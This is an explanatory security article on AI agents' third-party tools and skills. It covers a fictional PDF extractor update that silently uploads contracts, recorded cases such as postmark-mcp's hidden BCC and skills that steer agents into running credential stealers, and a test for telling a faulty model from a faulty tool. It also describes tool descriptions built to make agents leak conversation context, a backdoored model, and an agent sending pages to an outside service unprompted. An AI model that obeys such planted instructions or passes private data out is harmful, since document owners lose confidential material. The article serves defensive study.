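# When a third-party tool leaks an AI agent's documents: supply-chain compromise through plugins

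## How a PDF tool can leak documents while the agent works normally

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans a step, carries it out, takes in the result and continues until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. It acts mostly through tools, which are programs that read files, query databases or send messages when the agent calls them. Many of these tools come from outside publishers. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 177,000 community-contributed tools in a single ecosystem.

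Anyone who installs a third-party PDF tool runs a stranger's code. Software developers have faced this risk for decades through the libraries their programs depend on, and they call the harm that can enter through such a component a supply-chain compromise. The component may be malicious from the start or become harmful in a later release.

A compromised tool can leak documents without disrupting the agent's work. A user asks for the contents of a PDF, the agent calls an extraction tool, and the tool returns the correct text but also sends the PDF to an outside service. Sending data to a party with no authority to have it is called exfiltration. Here it happens in response to an ordinary request, without anyone tricking the model. The closest public case is postmark-mcp, an email tool that was found in September 2025 to be copying its users' outgoing messages to an outside address.

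### The parts of an agent

The model is the language model itself, which takes in text and produces text, including requests to call tools. It cannot open a file or a network connection on its own.

The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls the model requests, holds the permissions and keeps the log. The model and harness together make up the agent. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, and counts tools and the environment (where the agent runs, and which files and systems it can reach) as separate components. The broad sense suits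 an investigator better because the software that runs the calls also holds the record of them.

A tool has a name, a description, a list of the inputs it accepts, and code. The harness passes the first three to the model so that it can choose among tools. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also lists an output schema, a formal statement of what the result should look like, among a tool's parts. The code runs outside the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next step. This separation between the description and the code largely explains how a tool can leak documents while the agent works normally.

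Many tools reach agents through MCP servers, programs that offer tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. The harness connects to each server separately, requests a list of its tools, and sends it a message whenever the model calls one.

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic declared the format an open standard in December 2025 (Willison, 2026). A skill for reviewing contracts might include an extraction script and instructions to run it. The document would then be opened by a third party's code, even though no MCP server is involved.

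### What a local tool inherits from the machine

A local tool runs on the user's own machines, while a hosted tool runs on its publisher's servers. For local servers, the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes stdio, in which the harness starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it. On an ordinary computer, a subprocess runs under the same user account as the program that started it, so unless someone has set up restrictions, it can read any file and connect to any internet address that the account can.

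Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises harness developers to warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the program that launches them. It lists "no visibility" among the risks because users cannot see the commands a server executes. It recommends running such servers in a sandbox, a confined environment with minimal access to files and the network. An earlier revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), classed tools as arbitrary code execution.

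The protocol limits what a server receives in messages. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host application (the harness), and each server gets only the context it needs. A PDF tool therefore does not receive the lawyer's question about the contract. But this does not limit what the tool's process can do by other means. Hu and colleagues similarly note that a tool typically has no access to the user's prompt unless the agent passes it as an input, but it inherits the agent's access to the file system, where agents often keep their memory, reference documents and credentials.

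A PDF extractor only needs to read one file and return text, but by default it has all the permissions of the account it runs under. The leak in the example below uses just one permission the extractor doesn't need, the ability to make outbound connections. Other malicious code could use the rest.

### A contracts team and its extraction tool

This case and its figures are fictional. A company's contracts team uses an agent to read incoming agreements, pick out dates and clauses, and draft summaries. The agent handles 200 PDFs a day, averaging 1.5 MB each. It extracts their text with a local tool from an outside publisher. The tool also uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert scanned pages into text.

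The team installed version 2.3 of the tool, which works entirely offline. Version 2.4 then arrived as a routine update. It has the same name, description and inputs, and it extracts text at least as well. It also uploads a copy of each document to an outside service without the team's agreement. The stated purpose is "to improve OCR".

The leak works the same way whether or not the publisher really uses the documents to improve its OCR. The publisher has contracts that the team never authorised it to have, and the other companies that signed them have even less say in the matter.

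### One call with the offline version

With version 2.3 in place, a single request runs as follows.

1. A lawyer asks the agent to list the termination clauses in a lease and gives the file's location, `contracts/inbox/lease-0417.pdf`.
2. The harness sends the request to the model together with the tools on offer. For the PDF tool the model receives a name, `extract_text`, a one-line description, and a statement that the tool takes one input, the path of a file.
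3. The model selects the tool and produces a call: the name `extract_text` and the path of the lease. At this point none of the lease's contents have reached the model.
4. The harness checks its permissions, asks a person to approve the call if someone has configured it that way, and passes the call to the server.
5. The tool's code opens the file, reads it, runs OCR where a page is only an image, and returns the text.
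6. The harness records the result and passes the text to the model, which finds the termination clauses and writes the answer.

If the lease runs to 20 pages of 3,000 characters each, the extracted text is about 60 kB, or 4% of a 1.5 MB file. The model works from that text, while only the tool handles the whole document, including its signatures, stamps, handwritten notes and embedded metadata.

Even in this clean version, step 6 sends the extracted text to a provider's servers if the team uses a model that runs there. The team accepted this when it chose the provider, so it is not a leak. But it means the agent's machine already sends out contract text, so anyone looking for an unauthorised flow has to distinguish it from this authorised one.

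### The same call with the upload added

With version 2.4, steps 1 to 4 and step 6 happen exactly as before, but in step 5 the code opens the file, extracts the text, and also sends the file to the outside service. The harness gets back the same text in the same form.

| Where someone might look | Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Tool name, description and inputs; the path; the extracted text | The same |
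| Harness log | Time, tool name, path, returned text | The same |
| Operating system | The tool's process reads `lease-0417.pdf` | The process reads the file and also opens an outbound connection |
| Network | No traffic from the tool; the harness's usual traffic to the model's provider | In addition, about 1.5 MB to an unfamiliar outside address |

Most people running an agent can read only the two upper rows without extra work, and neither row shows the upload. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, advises clients to log tool usage for audit purposes. A harness that follows this advice will accurately record 200 extractions a day that all look normal. If the log omits the tool's version, an investigator cannot tell from it which extractions ran the new code.

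The harness also can't rely on the tool's status messages to reveal uploads. A local server can write these messages to a separate error channel, called stderr, but the transport rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) let the client capture, forward or ignore them. The client might therefore discard messages about uploads from an honest publisher, and a publisher hiding uploads wouldn't report them.

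The two lower rows do show a difference, provided it is recorded. An operating system can report which process opened which connection, but many installations keep no lasting record of this unless an administrator has turned on auditing for it. A network monitor can report the destination and volume of the upload, but usually not its contents, because the connection will almost certainly be encrypted.

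Upload volume and timing are poor alarms in this case. On a link that uploads at 20 megabits per second, sending 1.5 MB takes about 0.6 seconds, which is easy to miss within the normal variation in OCR time for a scanned page. The uploads total 300 MB a day. Over eight working hours, that is one document about every two and a half minutes and an average of roughly 80 kilobits per second, much less than a single video call. A threshold on total traffic probably would not catch this. Comparing one release with the next would immediately show the new contact with an outside address, since version 2.3 had no reason to contact one and never did.

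### Why correct text is no evidence of safety

A PDF tool can extract text correctly and also send out a copy of the file, because these are separate operations in the code. People tend to judge an extractor by whether its text matches the page, but a match doesn't show whether the tool also sent a copy of the file.

Suppose a reviewer thinks, before seeing any output, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a given release uploads documents. If an uploading release and a clean release return correct text equally often, a correct result gives the reviewer no reason to change that estimate. After 4,200 correct extractions, a month's worth at 200 a day for 21 working days, the estimate should still be 1 in 1,000.

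Automated checks on results would also miss the leak. MCP lets a tool publish an output schema, and the harness can verify that each result fits it. That catches a missing field or a number where there should be text, but nothing the tool did while producing a well-formed result. An accuracy test on sample documents has the same limitation, and if the uploads really did help the publisher improve its OCR, versions after 2.4 would score better on the test than version 2.3.

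The absence of errors doesn't show that a tool tried nothing. Kan and colleagues built test tools that performed unauthorised operations during ordinary calls, and designed them to return the normal result even when those operations failed. Similarly, a firewall could block every upload from version 2.4 while the contracts team's agent went on producing summaries without any error messages.

### Why the model has nothing to refuse

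Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but the agent's model had no reason to object because it never received or produced any text about sending the file anywhere. The lawyer's request was legitimate, the tool's description was innocuous, the call contained only a file path, and the result was the text of a lease.

Prompt injection, by contrast, succeeds only if the model goes along with it. An attacker places text where the model will read it, such as an email that tells the agent to forward the inbox. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into reasoning, constructing an action (choosing a tool and filling in its inputs) and executing it. Prompt injection corrupts the reasoning or the construction of the action. Version 2.4 leaves both intact and leaks the documents during execution, after the model's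 part in the call is over.

Version 2.4 breaks a property that Qu and colleagues call Tool Integrity. A component has this property when the system confines it to its declared interface and documented behaviour, so it cannot, for example, contact network addresses that the publisher never advertised. Qu and colleagues also found that defences for general-purpose agents mostly leave Tool Integrity out of scope, because those defences assume the tools are trustworthy and focus on how the model chooses and fills in its calls. A team could install several of them and be no better protected against the upload.

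If the publisher had documented the upload in full on page nine of the manual, version 2.4 would have behaved as documented and, on a literal reading of the definition, satisfied Tool Integrity. But the contracts would still have gone to a company that the team had never knowingly approved. A team therefore needs both a tool that behaves as documented and permission from the data's owner.

A more suspicious model with command-line access might have caught the upload, since it could in principle read the tool's source files before making the call. But nothing in a request about termination clauses would prompt it to do so. Reviewing code is a separate task that someone has to assign, and it sometimes fails.

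### What a person approves

Many harnesses can prompt a person to confirm each tool call. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. It also advises clients to show the user the tool's inputs before contacting the server, to prevent malicious or accidental exfiltration.

A confirmation box protects against leaks in which the sensitive material is in the tool's inputs. If a model were about to paste three paragraphs of a confidential contract into a web search, a person who saw the query could stop it. In the contracts team's case, the box shows `extract_text` and `contracts/inbox/lease-0417.pdf`. It looks the same for version 2.3 and version 2.4, and the right answer to "May the agent extract the text of this lease?" is yes both times. As Kan and colleagues put it, such confirmations authorise the invocation and do not verify the implementation.

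A lawyer who studied every approval box for a full minute would approve the same calls as one who clicked without looking, because the boxes don't show the information that would change the decision. Click fatigue is therefore not to blame for the leak, though at 200 documents a day the team would soon stop reading the boxes anyway. Anthropic reports that people sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and its own products let users mark a tool as always allowed.

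A harness could try to add more information from a tool's MCP annotations, which are short declarations about the tool's behaviour. One of them, `openWorldHint`, states whether the tool deals with outside parties. An offline extractor could truthfully set it to false, but version 2.4 could keep the same setting, and nothing in the protocol would show that it was now false. In a blog post on these annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers warn that an untrusted server can supply false ones, and they recommend network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration. They also observe that most clients treat installation as the signal of trust. In the contracts team's case, someone installed version 2.3, and version 2.4 inherited that trust.

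### When the tool runs on someone else's servers

If the extraction tool is hosted, the harness reaches the server over the internet, and every message to it is a web request. A server in the publisher's data centre cannot open `contracts/inbox/lease-0417.pdf` on the team's machine, so the call has to include the document or a link the server can fetch it from. A PDF inside a text message normally needs an encoding that makes it about a third larger, so a 1.5 MB file becomes 2 MB and the daily total becomes 400 MB.

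All of that leaves by design. The harness log will show it, a confirmation box can show it, and it will go to the network address the team expects. It would not be a leak as long as the team knew that the tool was hosted and had the right to share the contracts with its operator.

A hosted PDF server is safer than a local tool in one respect, because it receives only what the harness sends. It does not run under the user's account, so it cannot open the contracts archive or read a stored password. By contrast, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that MCP servers often expose tools with access to local files, credentials or logs.

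In other respects, the customer of a hosted tool has less evidence to work with. With a local tool, the upload in version 2.4 passes through equipment that the team controls, and a well-placed monitor could catch it. With a hosted tool, the equivalent leak happens on the operator's machines, when the operator copies the contracts into a training set for its OCR or passes them to a partner. The team's log, operating system and network look the same whether the operator deletes each document after extraction or keeps them all. The consent rules in the 2025 specification don't cover the operator's conduct either, because they apply to the host application, which is the harness on the customer's side of the connection. They require the host to get the user's consent before it exposes data to a server, and they forbid it from transmitting that data elsewhere without consent.

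Customers can't inspect a hosted tool's code either. Hu and colleagues point out that static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can't be applied to tools available only through a remote interface. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that the operator of a remote server can alter tool descriptions at will, with no action by the victim, while a local package changes only when the user installs an update. The operator can change the code behind a hosted service just as freely. Customers therefore have to rely on their contract with the operator, its reputation and whatever audits it will submit to. A remote server also typically serves many clients, while a local one usually serves a single client, according to Model Context Protocol's overview of the standard, so one careless or dishonest operator may hold documents from all its customers.

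A package can be installed on the team's laptop and run as a local process, yet do nothing there except forward each file to its publisher's online service. Its users may well think of it as a local tool, since they installed it and it runs under their account. It then has that account's privileges and also sends every document away. Version 2.4 is an intermediate case, because it does its extraction on the machine but still sends the file out. When approving a tool for confidential documents, it is therefore more useful to ask which machines will receive the file, and how the team would know if that list grew, than to ask whether the tool is local.

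## How a tool comes to send documents out, and recorded cases

Someone other than the publisher may have added the upload to version 2.4 of the contracts team's extractor. If the publisher added it, they may have seen nothing wrong with it. There are five ways a tool that does its job properly can start sending documents out.

| Route | How the contracts team would meet it | Is there a clean version to compare with? |
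|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the first version | A stranger publishes a working extractor that copies files from day one | No |
| Good tool changed later | The extractor is honest until its author, or someone who has broken into the author's account, publishes a bad release | Yes, the earlier releases |
| Impostor using a known name | The team looks for a well-known extractor and installs a stranger's copy of it | Yes, the genuine tool |
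| Compromised dependency | The extractor's own code stays the same, but a library it loads changes | Yes, the library's earlier releases |
| Poorly disclosed collection | The vendor gathers documents for its own business reasons and tells users badly or not at all | Sometimes |

The routes can combine, as with the email tool postmark-mcp, which was an impostor and also a working tool that changed later. The upload code might be identical on every route, but the team could expect different help from the publisher afterwards. A publisher who has lost control of an account has good reason to warn users, while one who added the upload on purpose may try to remove the evidence.

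### Tools that were malicious from the start

Some attackers publish a harmful tool and wait for people to install it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, describes the package `mcp-server-postgres` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It has the same name as the official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database, without the prefix that marks the official one. The package sends out data, including the computer's name, as soon as someone installs it, before any agent has called a tool.

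The security company Trend Micro described Mac malware that reached victims through skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The infection began with an ordinary-looking skill file and a supposed prerequisite that came with it. The malware then copied stored passwords, as well as certain types of file from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, where many people keep contracts.

Bitdefender Labs found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The figure covers only that early sample, so it doesn't give the odds that a tool chosen today is malicious.

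### postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark, an email delivery service, to send messages such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server for it in public on GitHub. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists the server's four tools: sending an email with a template, sending one without, listing templates and fetching delivery statistics. Another developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark had not published the genuine server there.

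Koi, a company that sells monitoring of software packages, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the copy worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added a single line, which put an outside address in the BCC field of every email the server sent. A BCC recipient gets the full message, and the other recipients can't see that anyone else received it. The address's domain looked to Koi like another of the developer's side projects.

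The model supplied only the recipient, subject and text. The server's code added the extra recipient afterwards. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the new line as telling agents to copy the emails, which would make it an instruction to the model. Koi and Semgrep both describe it as an ordinary line of program code, which would never have reached the model.

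In one respect, postmark-mcp was harder to spot than version 2.4 of the extractor would be, because version 2.4 has to contact a new outside address. The email server kept sending its messages to Postmark, whose systems delivered the extra copy along with the rest. A monitor that recorded only which addresses the tool contacted would have shown nothing new. The evidence was in the email logs, where Koi told users to look for the BCC address.

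This package was clean for only about two days, although Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September. A package can go through fifteen versions in a weekend, so a high version number is not a reliable sign of long use. The developer had a longer record, with 31 other npm packages and a GitHub profile full of genuine projects, but nothing in it gave a warning.

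Koi published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the bad release. ReversingLabs' scan result, *postmark-mcp*, shows that a version 1.0.18 also existed and classifies it as malware. The scan found no known vulnerabilities, exposed secrets or licence problems. Many routine package checks look for little else, so this package would have passed them.

The developer gave Koi no explanation when asked, but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones would keep copying emails until someone removed them. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on 26 September, lists every version of the package from 1.0.16 onward as malicious. Postmark said that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its own service remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials that had been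 sent by email.

The number of emails the developer received is unknown. Koi put it at 3,000 to 15,000 a day, and called this a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, treated each of the resulting 300 as a separate organisation, and supposed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the tool. Only the download count was measured, and it doesn't show how many people use the tool, because one user can download a package many times and automated build systems do so constantly.

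The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads, which fits the weekly figure because the package existed for only about ten days. Some of those downloads were of clean versions. If 2% of 1,500 downloads were in active use instead of 20%, the same method gives 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Even Koi's higher range would total 24,000 to 120,000 emails over the eight days before publication, and only if all 300 organisations had installed the malicious version on the first day.

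### Genuine tools in an attacker's hands

The developer of postmark-mcp controlled the package throughout. Attackers also publish bad releases of tools that belong to someone else.

A November 2025 OSV record lists versions 2.4.10, 2.4.11 and 2.4.12 of Postman's MCP server as malicious. Postman makes software for testing web services and is unrelated to Postmark. The record links to reports on Shai-Hulud, a worm. The Hacker News (2026) explains that it hijacks developers' npm publishing tokens and uses them to publish malicious versions of their packages. Users who installed Postman's official package would still have got the malicious release.

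Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reports a September 2026 compromise of MemOS, an open-source memory system for agents. The compromise affected an OpenClaw plugin on npm and a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Both packages installed programs that sent out developers' secrets.

Two months later an attacker published two malicious releases of Agent Framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the package had more than 192,000 downloads a month. The malicious releases still loaded Microsoft's genuine core package, so the framework worked as usual while the added code collected credentials. That code ran every time Python started in the affected environment, whether or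 not anyone used the framework. PyPI quarantined the first release, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second, with the code in a less conspicuous place.

In the MemOS and Agent Framework cases, the attackers stole credentials, which seem to be what people using this route want most. For a contracts team, that may be worse than losing documents one at a time, since a stolen password to the document archive exposes every contract in it.

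### The libraries underneath a tool

If the PDF extractor's author had built it on Agent Framework, the bad releases could have reached the contracts team without any change to the extractor's own code. Most tools are built this way, with a modest amount of their publisher's code on top of many libraries that other people maintain, and each library may load others.

James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, measured how much a tool's dependencies can change while the tool itself stays at one version. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server in Corelight's lab that an administrator had set to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, though nobody had touched the configuration. The program that launched the server downloaded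 the current library versions each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

Lagermann found drift on that server and reported no attack. But Help Net Security notes that a hijacked release may be live for only minutes or hours, so a server that fetches new libraries every couple of days has many chances to pick one up. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that 23 had a recommended installation method that pulls libraries from a public registry on each launch, installation or image build.

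For the contracts team, this means "version 2.3" might not be one fixed program. The OCR library it uses could change while the version number stayed the same, and the new library could contain the code that uploads documents.

### Skills that told the agent to steal

Skills consist largely of instructions, so an attacker can get the agent itself to start the theft. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes such a campaign in July 2026 on skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by Vercel.

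On 2 July the attacker set up a web domain and a GitHub organisation with names similar to Paperclip's, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole Paperclip project, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the genuine ones. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to seven places in the project, telling the agent that the supported way to install Paperclip included downloading and running a program from the attacker's server. The program searched the machine for credentials, checking 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer and 108 on Windows, and sent back what it found.

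The main skill files described ordinary tasks. They directed the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing, and some did so through another skill that referred to the guide. A reviewer who read just the main file would have found nothing wrong. Honest skill authors also split their instructions across files, so that a model loads only the part it needs.

Unlike in the contracts team's case, the model read the harmful instruction and produced the command, so this was prompt injection delivered through the supply chain. It also left different evidence, because a harness that logs commands would have recorded the download, and a confirmation box could have shown it. Zenity Labs found other triggers in the same campaign that needed no such instruction, including code that ran automatically during installation. So an investigator who finds a malicious skill can't assume that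 the model started the theft.

The same attacker also published two Python packages on PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks and ranked among the directory's trending items. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and their source within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. Defenders seem to scan published code much faster than published instructions, though two packages and one family of skills are weak evidence for a general rule.

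By 2 August the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of users and that the number of victims is unknown. Several of the skills had similar counts, each nearly 300,000, as would be expected if installing the set once added one to each skill's count.

### How often a tool is bad from the first version

The best-known cases involve tools that were legitimate at first and later became malicious, probably because those tools had time to gather users. Ox Security, a software supply-chain security company, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the results suggests that most malicious MCP servers were malicious from the start.

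The article doesn't state what two of the figures are percentages of. It reports that 67% ran on infrastructure the publisher controls, so nobody else could verify the code. This most naturally means 67% of all the MCP servers in the study, because the sentence before it is about MCP servers in general, but it could also mean 67% of those that Ox flagged as suspicious.

The article then reports that 82% were malicious in their first observed version. This figure makes sense only as a share of the malicious servers, because more than four in five of all MCP servers can't be malicious. Ox watched for about four months, so a server that became malicious before July 2026 would count as malicious in its first observed version even if it had been harmless for a year. If a survey had begun on 18 September 2025, postmark-mcp would have fallen into this group.

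Even with those corrections, the 82% is still relevant to the contracts team's defences. Comparing releases is effective against the kind of change the team suffered, but most of the malicious servers in Ox's study had no clean version available for comparison.

Ox also found that 22% of the flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description), while 16% ran code on installation or loading. For flagged agent skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Ox also found instructions directing agents to send data out in 44% of skills, probably counting only the flagged ones. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number of flagged components, so these percentages can't be used to work out how many tools are harmful.

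### Coding assistants that copied whole files

In January 2026 Koi reported that two extensions for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, worked as AI coding assistants but also sent users' files to servers in China. Like postmark-mcp, they closely match the PDF example, and in one way they match it better, because they took whole files.

To suggest the next line of code, the extensions sent about 20 lines around the cursor to an AI service, as users of coding assistants expect. But according to Koi, they also read the entire contents of every file a user opened, and again on every edit. The server could also trigger an extension to collect up to 50 files from the user's workspace at any time. Neither extension disclosed this.

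The Hacker News gives install counts of 1,340,869 and 151,751, and both extensions were still on the official marketplace when it reported the story. Koi reports the total as 1.5 million developers, which is too high because one developer may install an extension on several machines. Neither account gives the date the collection began, so it isn't clear whether the extensions were harmful from their first version.

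The comparison with the PDF case is limited because these extensions were the assistants themselves, while the extractor is a component that someone else's agent calls. A developer who picked one of these extensions at least chose a product that handles code, but the lawyer who asks about termination clauses may not know that the extractor exists.

### Why an honest OCR vendor might want the documents

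The extensions sent 20 lines for a purpose that users understood and whole files for one they didn't know about. The same distinction applies to document tools, and a publisher whose tool sends documents for a purpose users don't know about isn't necessarily trying to steal them.

Version 2.4's stated reason, "to improve OCR", could be true. OCR software is trained on examples and does worst on pages unlike them, such as faint scans, handwriting, stamps over text or unusual tables. Public document collections contain few confidential contracts, so a vendor that wants its software to read contracts better has reason to want its customers' pages. It may also need to see the page that caused an error in order to find a bug.

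That reason doesn't justify uploading every page. Suppose the team's 200 PDFs a day average 20 pages, and the extractor has trouble with 2% of the 4,000 pages. The vendor would learn most from those 80 pages, but version 2.4 uploads all 4,000. OCR programs can usually produce a confidence score for each reading. An extractor could use the scores to find difficult pages, then request permission to send those pages or only an image of the line it couldn't read.

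### Disclosed and silent collection

Many document tools for agents openly process files remotely. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, publishes automated audits of the skills it lists, with findings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner. Three audits of document skills show how much disclosure can vary. The audits give a scanner's opinions and are not evidence that any publisher kept or misused a document.

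ClawHub's *OkraPDF* covers a skill that sends PDFs to a remote service for processing. The scanner flagged the documentation for repeatedly instructing users and agents to upload files without warning them about privacy, retention or sensitive material. Most of its 29 findings are weaker because they concern example commands that contact the service's own address, as any remote PDF service requires.

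ClawHub's *WiseOCR* describes a "disclosed cloud OCR tool" that gives no explicit warning when a document leaves the machine. According to the scanner, users in an agent setting may assume that the processing is local.

Among document tools, ClawHub's *smart ocr* skill appears to be the closest recorded example to the contracts team's case. The skill handles vehicle papers, receipts and invoices. Its description covers image links and local files, but it also has a mode that searches the agent's saved conversations for recently uploaded images and sends them to an outside OCR service. The scanner rated this mismatch between description and behaviour as high severity, with 96% confidence. ClawHub's overview calls the skill "disclosed", while a finding further down the same page calls the transfer silent. Both descriptions have some basis, since the documentation explains how the mode works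 but the program gives no warning when it runs.

Every antivirus engine that checked the three skills found them clean (62 of 62 for smart ocr and 65 of 65 for each of the others). Antivirus engines look for malicious code, and a program that sends a document to an OCR service contains none. Their scans don't check whether the document's owner agreed to the transfer.

The City University of New York (CUNY) gives users of its OCR service better information. In a notice on *OCR Document Extraction*, it states that files go to Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, names the model that reads them and says that the provider doesn't store the data. It also gives an address to contact for local processing of sensitive material such as student or health records. The notice doesn't mention whether the university itself keeps a copy.

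A user can act on the CUNY notice because it names the recipient and offers an alternative before the upload happens. Collecting documents for training requires more, because the vendor keeps them for its own benefit. The person deciding needs to know which documents the vendor will take, how long it will keep them and who else will see them, and needs to be able to refuse and still use the extractor. If any of these terms change, that person needs to decide again. The team that accepted version 2.3 had agreed only to offline extraction.

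Agents make even good disclosure harder to deliver. The CUNY notice works because a person visits the page to upload a file. When an agent uses a tool, no person sees the tool's web page, and a warning in a skill's documentation reaches the model, which has no authority to consent for the company. The disclosure has to reach whoever installs the tool, and that person's decision will cover every document the agent handles, including future ones.

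Even the person who installed the tool may not have the right to agree to the upload, because a contract's confidentiality terms may forbid sharing it. This is separate from any legal duties the team has when a contract is shared. If the publisher had shipped version 2.4 with the upload switched off and plainly asked for sample pages, the team could have refused or sent a few pages from contracts that were already public.

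## Deciding whether the model or the supply chain failed

Suppose the contracts team's network monitor records connections to an unfamiliar address at the same times as the agent's extractions. The team now knows that contracts are leaving, but not which part of the agent is sending them. If version 2.4 of the extractor is responsible and the team replaces the model instead, the extractor will keep uploading. At 200 documents a day, it will leak another 2,000 contracts in two working weeks. If an instruction hidden in one of the PDFs caused the leak, replacing the extractor would leave the agent just as exposed to the next such PDF.

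### The substitution test

An investigator can tell whether the model or the supply chain failed by repeating the task during which the documents leaked and changing one part at a time. The test needs a copy of the agent on an isolated network that records every attempted connection and allows only traffic to the model's provider.

1. Run the original task with the same request, document, model and tool release until the leak appears. Keep the harness log and the network record.
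2. Replace the model and change nothing else.
3. Restore the original model and replace the tool with a clean copy.
4. If the leak has survived both changes, restore the original tool and replace the document with one the team wrote itself.

If the leak continues with another model but stops with a clean tool, the leak comes from the tool. If it stops with another model but continues with a clean tool, it comes from the model, or from text that only the original model obeyed. If only a new document stops it, the investigator should look for the cause in the old document. If none of these changes stops it, the cause is in a part the investigator hasn't changed yet, such as the harness or another tool.

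The second step is more decisive without the model. A short script can call `extract_text` with the path of the lease, as the harness would. If version 2.4 still uploads the lease, the upload doesn't depend on any model.

The clean copy should be an earlier release of the same tool, with the libraries it had at the time. A fresh installation of version 2.3 may fetch newer libraries, as happened on the server that Corelight observed, and one of those could contain the upload code. Another publisher's extractor is a poor substitute. Some extractors read the text stored in a PDF, including white text on a white background, while one that runs OCR on an image of the page will probably miss it. Changing publishers could therefore stop a leak caused by hidden text and wrongly implicate the original extractor. If a tool was malicious from its first release, no clean copy exists, and the script is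 the better test.

Replacing the model may send the lease to a second provider that the team never approved. The team can avoid this by running the replacement on its own hardware or by testing with a fake lease. Because a fake lease may lack whatever triggered the leak, it should keep the original's wording, layout and hidden text, with the names and figures changed.

The investigator should repeat each run several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If hidden text causes a leak in one run out of five, there is about an 11% chance that ten runs will show no leak, and about a 1% chance that twenty runs will show none. Program code usually behaves more regularly, but malicious code can wait for a particular date, file or machine. A leak during a run is strong evidence against a component, while a run without a leak is much weaker evidence that the component is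 clean.

The network record can also miss a leak. A tool like postmark-mcp, which leaked through the email service it was supposed to use, would not contact any unfamiliar address. If the tool is hosted, the test can't show what its operator does with the documents after receiving them.

### Five leaks compared

The table applies the test to five ways in which an agent can send out a document or other private data.

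| Case | Another model | A clean copy of the tool | Harness log | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's code uploads the file | Leak continues | Leak stops | An ordinary call with a file path | The tool's code |
| The tool's description induces the model to pass extra context | Leak often continues | Leak stops | A call whose inputs include the user's request or conversation | The tool's description and code, acting through the model |
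| Hidden text in a PDF steers the agent | Leak may stop | Leak continues | An extra call that nobody asked for, carrying private data | The document, acting through the model |
| The agent chooses an outside OCR service unprompted | Leak may stop | Leak continues | A call that sends the page to the service | The model's judgement and the agent's permissions |
| The model has a planted backdoor | Leak stops | Leak continues | A memory lookup followed by a web request | The model, as its supplier delivered it |

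As the table shows, the investigator needs the harness log as well as the network record, because a tool that uploads files and a tool whose description gets the model to send it the conversation can give the same results in both swaps. Only the tool inputs recorded in the log distinguish them.

The contracts team's case is in the top row. In a similar example from Qu and colleagues, hidden code in an image-generation skill reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and sends it to a remote server.

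### A description that draws out the conversation

The extractor normally doesn't receive the lawyer's question, but a publisher can write a tool description that leads the model to include the question in the call.

According to *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), such a leak happens only if the agent selects the malicious tool and passes it private context as input, and the tool's code then sends that input to the attacker. Earlier research had concentrated on getting the tool selected and on the malicious code, so the paper focuses on how the agent passes private context.

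The researchers trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions, rewarding it when an agent selected the tool and copied its own context into the tool's inputs. The descriptions present the private material as something the tool needs to work correctly, and contain no obvious command to leak it. The researchers then tested the tools on 200 simulated users whose requests, conversations and tool lists were not used in training.

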